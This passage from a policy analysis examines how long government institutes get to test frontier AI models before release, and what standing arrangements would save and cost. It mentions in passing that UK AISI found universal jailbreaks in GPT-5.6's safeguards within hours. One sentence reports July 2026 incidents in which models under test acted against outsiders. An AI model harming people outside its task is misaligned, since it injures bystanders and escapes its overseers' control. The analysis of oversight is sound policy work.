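Some of the setup happened after the evaluators had access. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks, checking the results for faults, and adjusting prompts and test environments. Staff then ran the full tests, and were still correcting a few bugs while they wrote up the findings. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they changed their agent software to help it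 recover from errors. An agreement signed in advance would not have saved them that work. Because of this work, the length of an access period also overstates the time evaluators spent on valid tests.

### Access times in 2025 and 2026

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, has the fullest list of access times. The blogger used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published dates and checked only some of them. The table gives a selection from that list, along with the 2024 test of Claude and the access dates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). One entry is CAISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic confirms in its system card that the centre had a week, which it used to test the model's advice to biology experts.

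| Model | Evaluator | Published time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Both institutes | 54 days from US agreement to release | Part of setup, testing, private report, and any wait for the model |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 4 weeks from access to release; 3 weeks of work | Testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days from access to release | End of setup, testing and private report |
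| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week | Testing |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a private biosecurity group | 8 days | Testing |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Four private red-teaming organisations | 36 days from access to system card | Testing and repairs |

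None of these figures measures setup time from the decision to test to the first valid result. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 entry gives the best clue to how much setup remains when a developer and an institute have already worked together. UK AISI got access on 22 September 2025 and Anthropic released the model on 29 September, so any trial runs had to fit into the same week as the tests. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". One week of remaining setup, as in the Osprey example, therefore looks realistic for a returning developer and may be too long.

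The list also gives some reason to doubt that familiarity leads to longer tests. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and then, less than three months later, three working days with Opus 4.6. UK AISI and Anthropic had worked together for well over a year by then, so it is more likely that Anthropic had less time to give than that paperwork was slow. Apollo Research made no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, says Anthropic's releases are only a month or two apart and argues that outside testers need more than a few days.

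GPT-5.6 is a more encouraging case. OpenAI says its long relationships with red-teaming organisations mean that testers don't start "from scratch" with each model, because they already know the company's safeguards and its rules on forbidden content. This is the clearest statement from a developer that repeat testing saves time. But OpenAI doesn't say how much time, and it attributes the saving to the testers' skill, which has little to do with contracts or clearances. The White House had also asked the company in June to limit the launch, which may have given testers more time.

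UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different forbidden requests), which often took only hours to develop. When testing works this way, *T* includes the developer's repairs as well as the evaluators' work, and an institute can't shorten the repairs by preparing in advance.

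### The European standard of 20 business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a minimum of 20 business days for testing, which doesn't include time to negotiate a contract or clear staff. The minimum is guidance for companies that have signed the Code, and neither institute can enforce it. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the minimum. METR's access to GPT-5 and the private testers' access to GPT-5.6 came much closer to 20 days.

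If Osprey's evaluators took four weeks instead of three, even a fully prepared test would delay the release by a week. To avoid any delay, the developer would have to leave six weeks between having a stable model and releasing it, or 11 weeks if nobody had prepared anything. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests may delay releases and take more of the developer's staff time. But they think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

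Nobody can know *T* for certain in advance, because UK AISI moves from automated tests to manual work, and then to full expert testing, only when the earlier results are worrying. If the expert stage takes four weeks, a model that goes through all three stages needs about six weeks. The models that worry evaluators most would therefore face the longest delays, but those delays are also the easiest to justify.

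### The pace of releases in autumn 2026

Developers are leaving less and less time for tests of that length. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). That is about one every 12 days. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, and the company added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to it on 22 September. An institute that wanted to test both companies' flagships before release would have needed two teams working in August.

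Suppose an institute gave each of the four Google models the same test as Osprey. With no preparation, each model would occupy the institute for ten weeks, and an average of nearly six tests would be under way at once for this one developer, by the same formula that gives the number of staff waiting for clearance. With everything prepared, each model would take five weeks and the average would be about three. If the institute had staff for only three tests at a time, any others would have to wait, and the wait would count as setup time.

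The number of releases overstates the testing work, because many new models are closely related to others. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so evaluators could measure their abilities once and test each set of safeguards separately. Cheaper versions of a flagship may need only a short automated check.

At this pace, few developers would accept a five-week delay. Google DeepMind could have released almost three more models in that time, so a developer would be tempted to skip the test or drop the model. Starting early without a standing agreement would not work either, because the lawyers would be negotiating over two or three models at once.

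Some evaluators would rather not tie their tests to a model's release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the most important barrier. The accidents of July 2026, when models under test acted against outsiders, support this view. If evaluators tested models throughout training, the release date would matter much less, but they would need access for months at a time and could hardly manage without standing terms and permanent staff.

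### What more than 40 evaluations show

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST. If they all came after the August 2024 agreements, the centre finished one about every 15 days. A small centre could not have done this if each test had been a major legal and technical project, so the count is good evidence that repeat testing is workable. Developers were still offering models after nearly two years, which suggests they found the process tolerable.

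NIST's total number of evaluations doesn't show that standing arrangements saved any time. NIST hasn't said when each evaluation started or how long it took, so outsiders can't tell whether setup was faster for the fortieth than for the first. The total also includes tests of public models. Even if later tests went faster, better software or more experienced staff could be the reason.

The institutes could show how much delay standing arrangements could remove by publishing five dates for each test: when the developer offered the model, when evaluators got their first valid result, when they finished testing, when they reported to the developer, and when the developer had originally planned to release. They could publish these a year later without revealing anything a competitor could use. So far they have been reluctant to give even basic facts. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*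 (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given UK AISI access before release, Kanishka Narayan replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on models being tested.

### Delays with other causes

Standing arrangements can't remove a delay that the developer chooses for its own reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

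If Osprey's developer postponed its release by six weeks in this way, *W* would rise from five weeks to 11, and the institute could do the whole job, including setup, with a week to spare. Cutting setup would then have no effect on the release date, although evaluators could use the weeks saved for deeper tests. The new safeguards would also need testing, and they might not be ready until near the end of the 11 weeks.

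### A rough estimate

For a developer that already works with an institute, standing arrangements could probably remove only a few more days of delay, or perhaps two weeks if the staff or the computer system still needs approval. Most of the benefit has already been achieved, since the main American developers have agreements and UK AISI has shown it can get results within a week of access.

For a new developer that is willing to wait, the saving could be several weeks, as in the Osprey example. It would start with the second model, because the first agreement still takes time to negotiate. A published standard contract could bring some of the saving forward to the first model.

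Cleared staff and an approved room would do little to reduce release delays, since developers wouldn't wait months for a secret test anyway. Having both would let the institute run secret tests that it would otherwise have to leave out.

### The cost of keeping a team ready

A team of 32 cleared evaluators would cost about $11.2 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 each. That is more than CAISI's whole budget if the Associated Press's figure of $10 million is right, and about three-quarters of it if IFP's figure of $15 million is. UK AISI's budget is about $80 million, so the same team would take up roughly 14% of it, or less at British salaries. The team would take up a similar share of CAISI's budget if Congress gave CAISI the $84 million a year that IFP recommends.

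The tests also need money, because harder ones have to be built as models improve. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws. Each costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them. Ten would cost up to a tenth of CAISI's smaller budget figure, and they would stop being useful for testing once they became public.

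Suppose the team spends half the year on pre-release tests and is idle for the other half, and the idle half costs $5.6 million. If having the team ready saves five weeks on each of four models, the public pays $280,000 for each week of delay removed. If it saves only one week per model, the public pays $1.4 million a week. Leading developers take in billions of dollars a year, so delaying a flagship model by a week could easily cost one of them more than either amount. The loss would be smaller than the new model's weekly sales, however, because many customers would keep paying for the old one. The $5.6 million also overstates the cost of the idle time, because evaluators can use that time to write tests and examine public models.

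If developers don't wait for evaluators, standing arrangements won't speed up releases, but they will give evaluators more time to test. For four models like Osprey, evaluators would gain 12 weeks of testing a year, at a cost of about $470,000 a week. Whether that is worth the money depends on what they find. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 suggest that even a few hours of testing can be valuable.

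A delay can also harm or protect people other than the developer's customers. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so holding such a model back leaves defenders without a useful tool. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. The delay also keeps the model away from attackers while its safeguards are still weak.

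Taxpayers pay for the standing team, but much of the benefit goes to the developer. American drug companies also benefit from faster government review, and since 1992 they have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, originally so that it could hire more reviewers and decide on new drugs faster. Critics worry that the agency has come to depend on the companies it regulates. An AI institute funded this way would depend on developers for money as well as models, so having the legislature set the fees would be safer than having the institute negotiate them with each company.
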